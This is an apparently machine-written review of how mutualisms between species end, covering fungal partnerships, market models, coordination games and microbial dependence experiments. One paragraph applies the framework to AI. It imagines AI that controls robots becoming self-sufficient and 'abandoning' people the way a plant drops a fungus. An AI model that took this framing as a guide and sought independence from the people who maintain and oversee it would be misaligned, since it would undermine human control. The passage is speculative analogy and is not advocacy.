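# Mutualism abandonment: what happens when a partner's service becomes available elsewhere

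## Three ways a partnership between species can end

About 70% of land plants get part of their phosphorus through arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi, which live in their roots, according to the review *Mycelial dynamics in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* (2025). Phosphorus hardly moves in soil, so a root soon exhausts the supply beside it, while the fungus reaches much further. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) reports up to 100 metres of fungal threads in a cubic centimetre of soil. These threads supply the root with phosphorus and some nitrogen, water and trace elements. In return, the plant gives the fungus carbon, as sugars and fats that it makes by photosynthesis. The association is about 450 million years old, but seed plants have lost it completely about 25 times, and the descendants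 of those plants live without it. Biologists call the loss mutualism abandonment when the plant gets its phosphorus without any partner.

A mutualism is an interaction between two species that benefits both on balance. A service is whatever one partner supplies to the other, such as phosphorus in this case, or pollination, defence or cleaning in others. Providing a service uses resources. The plant, for example, gives the fungus carbon that it could otherwise put into its own leaves and seeds. "Paying" and "trading" are shorthand here, since neither plant nor fungus calculates anything. The association spread because plants that gained more from the fungus than they lost by giving up carbon left more offspring.

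Ecologists often write mutualism as +/+ and parasitism as +/–, as in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. Each sign stands for the net effect on one partner. Any such association may both help and harm a host, and the balance determines whether the guest is a mutualist or a parasite, according to *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, a paper on a virus of gut bacteria.

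The fungus benefits the plant if the plant's reproductive success with the fungus, W(with), is greater than its success alone in the same place, W(without). A facultative partner does worse alone but can still survive and reproduce, so its W(without) is lower than its W(with) but above zero. An obligate partner cannot survive or reproduce alone, so its W(without) is zero. Autonomy is the ability to survive and reproduce without the partner.

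W(without) depends on the surroundings as well as on the species. *Partner dependency alters patterns of coevolutionary selection* reports an experiment on yeasts that exchange essential nutrients. The researchers changed how much the partners needed each other by changing the amount of those nutrients in the environment. The same yeasts could therefore be obligate partners in one medium and facultative in another. Dependence can also be unequal. A plant that grows poorly without AM fungi may still set seed, but in nature the fungi cannot complete their life cycle without a root to feed them. Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020), in *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, think biologists should examine this asymmetry more closely.

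### What an observer would see

Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms, in *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), describe three ways a mutualism can end: one side becomes parasitic, one side abandons the other and lives autonomously, or the mutualists go extinct. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (Kiers, Palmer and colleagues, 2010), which examines how mutualisms might evolve as environments degrade, also lists antagonism and abandonment, and adds a switch to new partners. Apart from extinction, which removes a species and not just a relationship, the two papers give three endings that both species can survive: antagonism, abandonment and partner switching.

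A partnership can end when one partner becomes a parasite. An AM fungus that has turned parasitic still fills the plant's root and takes its carbon, but it returns too little phosphorus, so plants grown without the fungus in the same soil outgrow those that have it. A botanist would have to run that comparison to detect the parasitism, because the root might look normal under a microscope. The plant can also be the parasite, as in species that have lost the ability to photosynthesize and live off the fungi in their roots.

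After partner switching, the roots hold a different organism that does a similar job. Pines switched more than 200 million years ago, when they took up ectomycorrhizal fungi, which are only distantly related to AM fungi. After abandonment, the roots hold no such partner, but the plant is healthy and gets its phosphorus another way, such as through cluster roots, which are dense brushes of fine rootlets and root hairs. After extinction, one partner no longer exists anywhere, and if the other was obligate and found no replacement, it has died out too.

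The number of losses counted depends on how broadly the observer defines "the partner." Werner and colleagues counted a loss only where a plant lineage had stopped associating with all AM fungi and had persisted afterwards. They did not count plants that dropped one AM species and kept another, which they expect to be considerably more common.

Turning parasitic and abandonment are easy to confuse because both leave a partner worse off than before. In the first, the host does worse with its partner than it used to, while in the second it does better alone. Suppose a plant sets 100 seeds with its fungus and 60 without. If the fungus began to withhold phosphorus, the 100 might fall to 50. The plant would then do better alone, and the fungus would gain at the plant's expense for as long as the interaction continued. Abandonment can happen even if the fungus delivers as much phosphorus as before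 for the same carbon. If a new kind of root raises the 60 to 110, selection favours plants that keep the fungus out, and the interaction ends without the fungus having done anything to make it harmful.

Protection against cheating therefore does not prevent abandonment. In many mutualisms, the host rewards productive partners and cuts off unproductive ones. These sanctions keep W(with) high but do not stop W(without) from rising.

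The definitions can overlap for a time. A plant in newly fertilised soil may go on feeding a fungus it no longer needs. If the plant grows worse than it would alone, the fungus counts as a parasite under the +/– test, even though the fungus itself has not changed. This can be called parasitism, but it is more useful to know whether the interaction then persists or ends.

Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. Twice, a moth lineage stopped pollinating and began laying its eggs in fruits that other moths' pollination had already produced. Selection for cheating does not seem to have been the cause. The moths shifted their season to reach unused seeds, and pollinating then served no purpose. They count as having turned parasitic because they still feed on the yucca, even though the change was set off by a service available elsewhere, the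 other moths' pollination. The presence of cheats also does not mean that a mutualism has ended. *The evolution of plant-insect mutualisms* (2006) describes cheating as ubiquitous in these partnerships, particularly among the insects, yet a great many of them have lasted.

Theory long predicted that mutualists would often turn parasitic, because a partner that takes the service and gives nothing back saves energy and resources. Bacteria are a fair test of this prediction because they evolve quickly and many of them benefit a host. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) examined 14 such partnerships and found breakdowns in four, all involving bacteria that had gone back to living without a host. The bacteria that produce light inside the bobtail squid, for example, had done so at least three times.

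In a larger reconstruction, *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists* (2013), Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues built a family tree of 405 bacteria, nearly all from a single phylum. They inferred 38 origins of mutualism, two reversals to parasitism and three to free life. When they instead chose the histories with the fewest changes, they got six or seven shifts from mutualism to parasitism and still three to free life. The results support the claim that both endings are rare in these bacteria, but don't show which is rarer.

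Family trees of living species may also miss some endings, because a lineage that turned parasitic and soon died out would leave no trace in them. Sachs and colleagues allow for this possibility. In the mathematical model of plant–fungus exchange in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025), some simulated pairs go through a phase of parasitism and end in extinction, while others come out of it as stable mutualists. Extinction may matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because mutualist lineages in the 405-species tree appeared to die out faster than they split into new ones.

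### Where the substitute comes from

A substitute is any other source of the service, and it can come from three places. The first is the surroundings. In phosphorus-rich soil, a plant can take up the phosphorus it needs through its own roots, and its exchange with the fungus may stop. Werner and colleagues exclude such cases from their study because they can be temporary. A plant that still has the genes for the partnership could resume it once the soil became poor in phosphorus again.

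A species' own ability to do what its partner did is harder to take away than a service provided by its surroundings. Some flowering plants whose ancestors relied on animals for pollination evolved large amounts of small, light pollen and went back to wind pollination. This counts as a change in the plants rather than in their surroundings because the wind was already there.

Another partner can also provide the substitute, as when plants that birds had pollinated came to depend on insects. This is partner switching, because the plant still depends on another species. If the substitute comes from the surroundings or from the plant's own abilities, the partnership ends in abandonment.

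A few cases don't fit the scheme well. Carnivorous plants get minerals from the insects they digest, and Werner and colleagues reasonably class them with abandonment, since the insects are prey rather than partners. They put plants that parasitise mycorrhizal fungi in the same class, which is more debatable. Where a plant now lives off the same kind of fungus its ancestors fed, the interaction has continued but now harms the fungus, so "turning parasitic" describes it better.

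### A new source, or a failed supplier

A plant that has lost its old partner and has a working substitute looks the same whichever happened first. The substitute may have arrived first and made a good partner redundant, or the partner may have failed first, and only the plants that acquired a substitute survived. Evidence about how mutualisms end often does not distinguish between these two cases.

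Ant-plants are a fairly clear case of failure. The Hydnophytinae, the largest group of them, shelter ants in hollow chambers in exchange for the ants' services. Chomicki and Renner (2017), in *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, traced 12 losses of this partnership and tied them to high altitudes, where ants are scarce. Plants there gained little from growing chambers for so few ants, so the partnership could end without a better alternative appearing. Chomicki and Renner suspect that changes in partner abundance often drive this kind of return to autonomy, at least where the plant never specialised in one species of ant.

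A failing partnership can also lead a species to evolve its own substitute for its partner's service. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025) describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. When experimenters exposed them to stresses that threatened the survival of both, the mutualism broke down. No outside source of amino acids had appeared, but relying on a struggling partner had become a handicap, and the ability to live alone evolved in response.

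Werner and colleagues find that plants can evolve an alternative to AM fungi either before or after losing them. Some lineages seem to have acquired the alternative first, after which selection no longer maintained the old partnership. Others lost the fungi first, possibly because genes needed for the association broke down, and then evolved an alternative quickly enough to persist. In those lineages, the fungus may still have been providing its service when the plant lost the ability to associate with it. The team adds that parasitic fungi could have helped start some of the switches. A living plant with cluster roots and no fungi could have resulted from any of these histories.

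To tell whether a mutualism ended because the old partner failed or because a substitute became available, researchers would need to know whether that partner was still present, and as good as ever, when the interaction stopped. This is seldom possible for breaks that happened tens of millions of years ago. The distinction matters because if a substitute is enough to end a mutualism, even a partner that never fails can be abandoned.

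The same terms apply to artificial intelligence, which currently needs people for electricity, chips, repairs and data. If robots run by AI took over that work, AI would be meeting these needs itself, provided AI systems and the machines they control count as a single party. If AI then stopped dealing with people, that would be abandonment rather than partner switching. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with the machines and industry to maintain and copy themselves if every human died. A biologist would call this autonomy.

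## The view that a partner is kept only while it is the cheapest source

Biological market theory gives the clearest reason to expect that a substitute alone can end a mutualism. Noë and Hammerstein treated organisms that exchange services as two classes of traders in *Biological markets* (1994) and a shorter article of the same title (1995). Earlier models of cooperation mostly dealt with what would stop two individuals from cheating when they were stuck with each other and their only alternative was not to cooperate. In a market there are other partners too, and selection favours organisms that get the best deal on offer, so a partner is worth only what it provides beyond the best alternative.

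Noë and Hammerstein mainly considered rival partners. They allowed that non-living sources might affect how much a service could be traded for, but left them out of their models. Two decades later, in *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) made the broader point using the example of a basket of cherries. The buyer and the farmer both gain from the sale, but even if the farmer's cherries are good, the buyer may refuse it if another farmer offers a better deal or if picking cherries takes little effort. Buying from another farmer corresponds to partner switching, and picking the cherries corresponds to abandonment.

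An alternative can also change the terms of a partnership that continues. To show this, Noë and Hammerstein imagined a snake that guards a nest in the desert and a bird that lays its eggs in the same nest and shades it with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A short tail reduces the bird's reproductive success by the equivalent of one egg, and a long tail reduces it by three. If only one bird turns up, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail length, so selection favours short tails. If two birds turn up for one place, the snake can choose the one with the longer tail, so selection favours long tails. Having a second bird to choose from therefore raises the number of the snake's eggs that survive from four to six, even though the snake accepts only one bird.

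Real animals show similar effects. Cleaner fish eat parasites and dead skin off other fish, known as clients. Hammerstein and Noë report that clients confined to one cleaning station get worse service than clients that can swim to another. When researchers enabled a low-ranking female in a group of wild vervet monkeys to provide food to the others, they groomed her in return. They groomed her significantly less once a second female could also provide food.

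In both cases the terms of the exchange changed but the partnership continued. An older experiment comes closer to showing abandonment. Some ants protect scale insects and feed on the sugary liquid that the insects excrete. According to Noë and Hammerstein, M. J. Way found in 1954 that giving the ants a better source of sugar, and changing nothing else, was enough to make them eat the insects instead of tending them. The experiment concerns the behaviour of living ants, though, not the evolutionary loss of a partnership. It also shows that a partner that is no longer needed may be harmed rather than just abandoned.

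The theory applies only where traders can compare and refuse offers, and where nobody takes the service by force. In one of the 1994 models, searching for another partner takes a lot of effort, and accepting any partner remains a stable strategy even when partners are plentiful. Noë (2023), on the website *Biological Markets*, accepts that the older models of two fixed partners work reasonably well where choosing and switching take a lot of effort. An inferior partnership may therefore survive if a substitute is hard to find or start using.

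### How a useful partner stops paying

An invented example shows how a substitute can make a reliable partner not worth its cost. Suppose that a plant gets x units of phosphorus through its own roots and has fitness V(x) = 10x/(x + 2). Each extra unit raises fitness by less than the one before: the second adds 1.7 and the seventh only 0.3. The fungus delivers 4 more units, and the carbon it takes costs the plant 2 units of fitness. The plant's net gain from the fungus is

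V(x + 4) − V(x) − 2 = 80/((x + 2)(x + 6)) − 2.

| Phosphorus from the plant's own roots (x) | Fitness alone | Fitness with the fungus | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.67 | +4.67 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.14 | +1.81 |
| 2.63 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.50 | 6.33 | −1.17 |

The plant is obligate when it has no phosphorus of its own and facultative when it has one unit. Beyond about 2.6 units, the plant does better without the fungus, even though the fungus still delivers the same 4 units for the same carbon. The result is the same whether the plant's own supply rose because a farmer fertilised the soil or because the plant evolved better roots.

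If the plant with six units cannot keep the fungus out, it loses 1.17 units of fitness. Like the plant in newly fertilised soil mentioned earlier, it then counts as the victim of a parasite, although the fungus has not changed. Such plants may well be common, since Graham and Eissenstat note in *Host genotype and the formation and function of VA mycorrhizae* (1994) that few plants have evolved ways of preventing infection by these fungi completely. A botanist who finds that AM fungi are holding back plants in rich soil therefore can't conclude that the fungi have begun to cheat.

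Even at six units, the fungus's phosphorus adds 0.83 to the plant's fitness, so a fungus that reduced the plant's fitness by only 0.5 in return would be worth keeping. A better alternative ends the partnership only if the old partner cannot reduce what it takes by enough. This point is related to the economists' idea of comparative advantage, which comes up again with AI and people. The fungus can reduce what it takes only so far, because it needs enough carbon to gather the phosphorus and reproduce.

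The example assumes that each additional unit of phosphorus adds less to fitness than the one before. If every unit added the same amount, the plant's own supply would not affect the value of the fungus. The example also assumes that the fungus supplies only phosphorus. Real fungi also supply nitrogen and water, so a plant with plenty of phosphorus might still benefit from the partnership. An observer who measured only phosphorus could then wrongly predict that the partnership would end.

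### When a partner's value depends on the neighbours

So far, the fungus has been assumed to be equally useful to a plant however many other plants feed it. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, drop that assumption and use a coordination game, a model in which an option is more beneficial when more players take it. Economists have used such games to study the adoption of new technologies. For plants, the reasoning is that an exchange with few participants is unreliable, while a larger one may provide a steadier supply and withstand shocks better. Levin and Loch-Temzelides assume this effect and do not measure it.

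Each plant in the game either has the fungus or lives without it. For convenience, call these plants mutualists and loners. Plants do not deliberate about which to be. Whichever type has the higher payoff becomes more common in the next period. The payoffs meet three conditions:

- When every plant is a mutualist, each earns more than a loner ever could.
- A mutualist's payoff never falls when more plants become mutualists, and a loner's never falls when more become loners.
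- Loners earn more when mutualists are few and mutualists earn more when they are many, with a range in between where the two types earn the same.

In a hypothetical group of ten plants, each mutualist gains one unit for every other mutualist, while a loner always gains 4. If all ten are mutualists, each gains 9, and a plant that loses the partnership drops to 4, so selection works against leaving the partnership. If five of a mutualist's nine neighbours leave, it gains 4, the same as a loner. If a sixth leaves, it gains 3, and selection favours leaving.

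Suppose next that the substitute improves and a loner earns 7. Full partnership still pays 9, but a much smaller disturbance can now start the collapse, even though no fungus has cheated. Three departures are enough, because a mutualist with six others left earns only 6. Rejoining is also harder. When loners earned 4, a plant gained by rejoining if five others were already mutualists, but now it needs eight.

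A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player could do better by changing alone. In the model's equilibria, all plants are mutualists, none are, or some are. Complete abandonment is an equilibrium even though every plant would do better in a full partnership, because a single plant that took the fungus back would be worse off. The ten-plant example has no lasting mixture. With five mutualists, a sixth plant would gain by joining them. Mixtures can last in the full model because of the range in which both types do equally well.

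Under selection alone, a population would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached. Levin and Loch-Temzelides therefore add chance by giving every plant a small probability, ε, of taking up one of the two options at random in each period. A move that needs k such changes at once takes on the order of 1/ε^k periods to occur. In their example with 12 plants, a population needs at least seven simultaneous changes to leave full partnership, three to leave complete abandonment and one to leave a mixture. If ε were 1 in 100, the waits would be roughly 100 trillion, a million and 100 periods. The population would spend most of its time in full partnership, but would eventually leave it.

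The same arithmetic explains why most transitions pass through partial states. In the 12-plant example, mixtures with three, four or five mutualists are equilibria, and from six upwards the population moves to full partnership. A direct jump from none to six would take about a trillion periods at the same ε. A jump to three takes about a million, and from there the population can drift upwards one plant at a time because selection doesn't push it back. Direct switches also appear to be rare in the reconstructed history of seed plants, but this match gives the model only limited support, because its intermediate equilibria exist only if mutualists and loners have equal payoffs across a range of mutualist numbers. If the payoffs crossed at a single point, as they do in the ten-plant example, there would be no intermediate equilibria.

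Levin and Loch-Temzelides also simulated 50 plants. They first assumed that mutualists did better when they made up more than 70% of the population, and that loners did better when mutualists made up less than 20%. In one run, the population went from partnership to abandonment and back, and spent about 8% of the time in between. They then raised the two thresholds to 80% and 40% to represent a partnership with a lower ratio of benefit to cost. Over a long period, the population stayed mostly near complete abandonment. Each plant had a 20% chance of a random change in every period, a rate they chose for illustration because real transitions are too infrequent to simulate. The runs show the direction in which a more easily obtained substitute shifts a population, but not how fast.

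In this model, the view that a partner is kept only while it is the cheapest source still holds for an individual plant, but not always for the population. The partnership can disappear while it is still the best source for everyone, because its value to each plant depends on how many others still take part.

Halloway, Heath and McNickle (2022), in *When does mutualism offer a competitive advantage?*, reach almost the opposite result, because plants in their model compete for the nutrients that the fungus brings. Let B be the benefit of those nutrients and c the loss from giving up carbon. A mutualist growing beside a loner gains B − c. Beside another mutualist, it shares the nutrients and gains B/2 − c. If c is greater than B, the partnership disappears, and if c is less than B/2, every plant becomes a mutualist. Between those values the two types coexist, and the fraction of plants that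 are mutualists is 2(1 − c/B). If B is 4 and c is 3, for example, half the plants are mutualists.

Larger neighbourhoods make full partnership harder to reach because more plants divide the same nutrients. When ten plants compete and the benefit is four times the cost, the model's formula gives a stable population with about 40% mutualists. In the ten-plant coordination example, by contrast, a group with four mutualists would lose all four.

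The disagreement matters most for predicting whether a lost partnership will return. In Halloway and colleagues' model, the first plant to take the fungus back gains more than any later one, so the partnership returns whenever B exceeds c. It disappears permanently only if a substitute makes the fungus a net loss even for a plant with no competitors for the fungus's nutrients. In the coordination game, the first plant to return is worse off for doing so, and a temporary setback can have lasting effects.

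*The benefits of mycorrhizae are frequency-dependent* (McNickle, Guinel and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary peas with a mutant that differs by one gene and cannot host AM fungi. The team grew plants alone, with their own type and with the other type, in 90 pots. The ordinary peas had a significant advantage when the two types competed, but the types did not differ when each grew with its own kind. The team estimated that plants gained 0.6 grams of pods from the fungus and lost 0.1 grams by hosting it, whereas they gained 22.2 grams from the nitrogen they took up themselves and lost 9.4 grams in acquiring it. Since half of 0.6 is more than 0.1, Halloway and colleagues' rule would predict that all the plants become mutualists.

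The fungus thus helped most when the neighbour did not have it, as Halloway and colleagues' model requires. This does not refute the coordination game. The researchers had mixed live fungus into every pot, so no pea depended on its neighbours to keep the fungus going. Two plants in a pot for 60 days were also unlikely to reveal a benefit that appears only when many plants take part. Both effects may be real. The fungus may need a minimum number of plants to support it, and plants may crowd one another once there are many. The mutant also cannot host nitrogen-fixing bacteria, so any that survived in the pots could account for part of the difference.

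### How the fungus responds

Both models hold the fungus's behavior constant. Levin and Loch-Temzelides justify this by noting that AM fungi rarely seem to exploit plants, and they accept that a more general model would let both partners choose strategies. Halloway and colleagues use a fixed benefit and a fixed cost, and their plants have either a full partnership or none, whereas a real plant can give a fungus more or less carbon. Their model also leaves out the effect that drove the break-even calculation, because mutualists and loners draw equally on the free nutrients in the soil. Those nutrients cancel out, so richer soil has no effect in the model. Halloway and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with at least some experiments, in which extra nitrogen reduced the partnership.

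*Preferential allocation, physio-evolutionary feedbacks, and the stability and environmental patterns of mutualism* (Bever, 2015) gives a reason to expect worse service from a plant's fungi when the soil supplies more phosphorus, whereas a market supplier facing a new competitor would be expected to offer more for less. In the paper's model, one type of fungus delivers phosphorus to the plant and another does not. Delivering phosphorus slows growth, so the helpful type grows more slowly unless the plant directs enough extra carbon to it. The plant directs carbon according to how much phosphorus it still needs. In richer soil it needs less, so the unhelpful type becomes more common.

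With Bever's illustrative values, the helpful type takes over completely if the soil supplies 20% of the phosphorus a plant needs. At 40% it makes up about 62% of the fungi, and at 70% only 21%. For each unit of phosphorus from the fungi, the plant gives 2 units of this extra carbon in the first case, 2.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The amount rises as the soil supplies more phosphorus because more of the carbon goes to fungi that give nothing back.

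Field evidence supports the direction of this effect. Bever cites studies in which fungi from phosphorus-rich soils took up less phosphorus than fungi from poor soils, and others in which fertiliser made root partners less efficient. The pattern may not be general, because in one study legumes favoured their best nitrogen-fixing bacteria just as strongly when the soil contained more nitrogen.

If a similar change in the break-even example reduced the fungus's delivery from 4 units to 2 while it took as much from the plant as before, the partnership would stop being worthwhile for the plant at about 1.6 units of soil phosphorus instead of 2.6. The soil phosphorus would have made the fungus a worse partner as well as providing an alternative to it. A biologist who arrived later would find a fungus delivering little phosphorus in phosphorus-rich soil and might conclude that the fungus's poor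 service ended the partnership, although the soil had changed first.

*A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions*, by Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare, presents a model in which the amounts of plant, fungus and soil nutrient all change together. When the fungus brings the plant more than it takes, the model can have a threshold below which the partnership collapses because there is too little plant to feed the fungus or too little fungus to help the plant. This gives some support to the idea that a partnership needs a minimum size, though the threshold concerns the mass of the two species, not the number of plants taking part. Richer soil makes such a threshold less likely. It also raises the amount of plant that could live without the fungus far above the amount that lives with it. The fungus can still persist because plants in this model cannot shut it out,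 which leaves the plant trapped, as in the break-even example.

Hammerstein and Noë describe a model by Wyatt and colleagues in which plants and fungi can both adjust their terms of trade. Each side can in principle gather both carbon and phosphorus, and each passes some of what it gathers to its partners. Trade lasts only if individuals face enough competitors of their own kind, which fits the large networks in which real plants and fungi exchange nutrients. The model also suggests how the fungi may have come to depend on plants for carbon. Competition for plant partners favoured fungi that put all their effort into gathering phosphorus, and these fungi would probably have lost any ability to obtain carbon directly, leaving them no other source to switch to.

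## The view that long dependence rules out a return to autonomy

On the lock-in view, many species in old partnerships can no longer go back to living alone, because a species loses more of its own abilities the longer it relies on a partner. An arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungus that cannot get carbon without a root, for example, has to stay in the partnership however unfavorable the exchange becomes.

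A species that does a job for itself keeps the genes for it, because individuals with broken copies leave fewer offspring. Once a partner does the job, those individuals leave just as many offspring as the rest, and the broken copies can spread by chance. They spread faster if the working gene used a lot of energy or other resources. *Q&A*, a primer on hosts and their microbes, gives both explanations for the small genomes of bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. Selection may have favoured losing genes for things the host already supplied, or harmful mutations may have built up because the bacteria live in small populations with no opportunity to recombine their genes.

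Regaining an ability is harder than losing it, because there are many more ways to break a gene than to repair it. *The evolution of barriers to exploitation* applies this reasoning to microbes that can no longer spread between unrelated hosts and pass only from a host to its offspring. At first, new mutations could restore the lost ability. But the microbe's other adaptations for spreading are now a burden, so selection removes them, and a return becomes less likely over time.

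To illustrate the imbalance with invented numbers, suppose that a billion bacteria have a working gene, that a change at any of 1,000 positions would ruin it, and that each position changes with a probability of 1 in 10 billion per generation. About 100 cells with newly broken copies then appear in every generation. If all the cells had the same single fault, the one change that reversed it would appear about once in ten generations. If they had two faults and needed both repairs at once, the wait would be about 100 billion generations. It would be shorter if cells with one repair survived long enough to acquire the other, but still far longer than for a single fault. With the same mutation rate, a population of 10,000 insects would wait about a million generations for the single repair. A return to autonomy should therefore be easiest in bacteria.

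### From using a vitamin to needing it

Some algae have gone from using vitamin B12 optionally to needing it. Only bacteria and archaea make this vitamin, in a process of more than 20 steps, and over half of the microalgae surveyed cannot grow without it. Kazamia, Helliwell and colleagues (2016), in *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*, trace the difference between algae that need B12 and those that don't to a single enzyme.

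All these algae have to make methionine, an amino acid. One enzyme for this, METH, works only with B12, while another, METE, works without B12 but less efficiently. An alga with both enzymes can use B12 where bacteria provide it and do without it elsewhere, but an alga with only METH always needs it. *Chlamydomonas nivalis* needs B12, but its close relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* does not. Species that need B12 are scattered across the family tree of algae, which suggests that METE disappeared many times. Several of these species still carry the remains of the METE gene, too damaged to work.

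Helliwell and others saw the same loss happen in the laboratory. They grew *C. reinhardtii* with more than 100 times the B12 found in natural waters, and in fewer than 500 generations a line appeared in which METE no longer worked. A transposable element, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome, had inserted into the gene. Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) write in *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph* that the new strain emerged from selection for rapid growth at high B12. The loss may therefore have been beneficial rather than merely harmless.

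At first the alga's dependence on B12 was reversible. When the transposable element moved out of the gene, it restored the original sequence and the alga no longer needed B12. In one case, however, it left nine extra base pairs behind, and the resulting strain, metE7, has been stably dependent ever since. A biologist who grew both kinds of dependent alga with plenty of B12 could not have told from their growth which could regain independence.

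Dependence can be even easier to reverse than this. A fast-growing strain of the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechococcus* needs B12 although it still has metE, a gene that could make it independent of the vitamin. *Development of a Biotechnology Platform for the Fast-Growing Cyanobacterium Synechococcus* describes a search for a version that was cheaper to grow. The researchers spread the bacteria on plates without B12 and picked out the colonies that grew anyway. The fastest had two changed DNA letters a short distance in front of metE, where the sequences that switch a gene on often lie.

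The lock-in argument rests on the assumption that a broken gene does no harm while the partner provides the service, which is true only if the partner provides enough. Bunbury and colleagues grew metE7 with *Mesorhizobium loti*, a soil bacterium that releases B12, in a medium with no added vitamin and no food for the bacteria except what the alga released. Both grew, but metE7 grew more slowly and reached a lower density than its ancestor and the repaired strain did with the same bacterium. The bacteria apparently supplied too little B12 for it. Bunbury and colleagues conclude that algae may lose METE only where bacteria provide a lot of the vitamin. A supply that is often interrupted should preserve the working gene, because every shortage removes the algae that have lost it.

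### The Black Queen hypothesis

Some of an organism's abilities also help its neighbours. *Prochlorococcus*, the dominant photosynthetic microbe in nutrient-poor tropical seas, grows in water containing hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic to it. Most similar microbes break the peroxide down with an enzyme encoded by the gene katG, but no known strain of *Prochlorococcus* has this gene. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in the open ocean. Kazamia and colleagues report an estimate that losing the enzyme reduced a cell's need for iron by 0.2%. *Prochlorococcus* can do without the enzyme because other bacteria, such as *Alteromonas*, remove peroxide from the surrounding water, and it grows better when they are present.

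J. Jeffrey Morris and colleagues based the Black Queen hypothesis on this case. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid because it carries the most penalty points. A lineage that stops breaking down peroxide saves resources as long as enough others continue. Each loss leaves fewer microbes breaking it down, until the remaining ones cannot stop without poisoning themselves and the rest of the community. They continue only because the others lost the ability first. If these remaining microbes disappeared, the whole community could collapse.

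The hypothesis explains how dependence can evolve without any exchange between partners, but it covers only functions whose benefits leak to others. Kazamia and colleagues point out that it also relies on severe nutrient shortages to make the savings from losing a function worthwhile. *C. reinhardtii*, however, lost METE when B12 was abundant, so they propose a different sequence called Foraging-to-Farming. An alga first uses B12 wherever it finds it, then loses METE during a long period of good supply. When B12 becomes scarce again, selection favours algae that release more carbon, because they keep more B12-producing bacteria alive around them.

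The two accounts differ on what the supplier gets. In the Black Queen hypothesis the helpers carry a burden, whereas in the other account the bacteria receive food in return and may benefit from the alga's dependence. In Bunbury and colleagues' cultures, *M. loti* reached similar densities with metE7 and with algae that did not need the bacterium, so dependence alone had not made the alga a better host. This is expected at the start of the sequence, before selection has had time to favour algae that provide more to their bacteria, but it means the experiment provides no support for the second half of the account.

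Once two organisms depend on each other, however, further evolution can tie them more closely together. *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* describes a community of gut bacteria and yeast engineered to need substances from each other. Both partners evolved to take up more of what they received. The bacteria, and in at least one case the yeast, also evolved to provide more at a cost to themselves. The paper's term for this general tendency is "partner addiction".

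### Do less dependent partners leave more often?

If lock-in is real, a species that can manage alone should return to autonomy more often than one that can't. Chomicki and colleagues checked this prediction and two others in their review of mutualistic dependence. They also expected partners with different levels of dependence to have different protections against cheating, and the outcome of obligate partnerships to vary less with the surroundings. They found evidence for all three. They identified four main pathways by which dependence evolves, and stressed that species take diverse paths both towards it and away from it. They therefore predict only that returns to autonomy become less frequent, which is a weaker claim than that long dependence rules them out.

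The ant-plants described earlier fit the prediction. Chomicki and Renner found that every loss of the partnership happened in plants that housed many kinds of ants, rather than in plants specialised on particular ones. The size of the entrance holes to a plant's chambers determines which ants can get in. Hole size had barely changed in the specialised species but evolved rapidly in lineages that had lost their ants.

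This is good evidence that specialised partnerships last longer, but specialisation is not quite the same as dependence. A plant that accepts only one species of ant may still do fairly well without ants, and one that accepts ten species may die without them. Generalist plants may also have been better able to spread to the high altitudes where the losses occurred, so part of the difference may be due to where the plants lived.

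Extinction can also hide the end of a mutualism, because a species that cannot live without its partner may die out when the partner is lost. *Differences in the fitness effects of traded resources shape traits and persistence* reports an experiment with communities of several mutualists. When the mutualists had to rely on each other, the strains that suffered most without the traded resource were more likely to go extinct. The pattern changed when the resource was also available from outside. Deeply dependent species may thus return to autonomy less often partly because fewer of them survive long enough to do so.

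Megan Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had exaggerated how fragile mutualisms are. Cheats that clearly gain by exploiting their partners are harder to find than theory suggests, and few mutualists seem to have evolved into parasites. Her argument is a useful corrective, but most of it concerns cheating rather than abandonment. A mutualism's long history also does not show whether the partners stayed together because they had lost the ability to live apart or because nothing better had come along.

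### Bacteria that must exchange amino acids

Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities because researchers can create the dependence themselves and observe the result. Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022), in *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, used two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one lacking a gene for making the amino acid tryptophan and the other a gene for making tyrosine. In an earlier experiment, each strain had evolved to release more of the amino acid the other needed, even though this reduced its own fitness.

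The team grew the strains together without added amino acids, so each depended on the other. They also grew each strain alone with both amino acids supplied. They moved a sample of every culture into fresh medium every three days, 15 times in all. After the first transfers, they added one of four antibiotics and kept raising the dose. They had 80 cultures for each combination of strain and antibiotic.

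The mutualists died out more often under all four drugs. Ampicillin and kanamycin, which kill bacteria, eliminated every pair, but some pairs survived chloramphenicol and tetracycline, which stop bacteria from growing. Pauli and colleagues tested the survivors and found that some descendants of the tyrosine strain could grow without tyrosine. This was much more common in bacteria that had lived with the partner than in those that had lived alone on supplied amino acids. None of the 540 colonies descended from the tryptophan strain, drawn from 60 populations, could grow without tryptophan.

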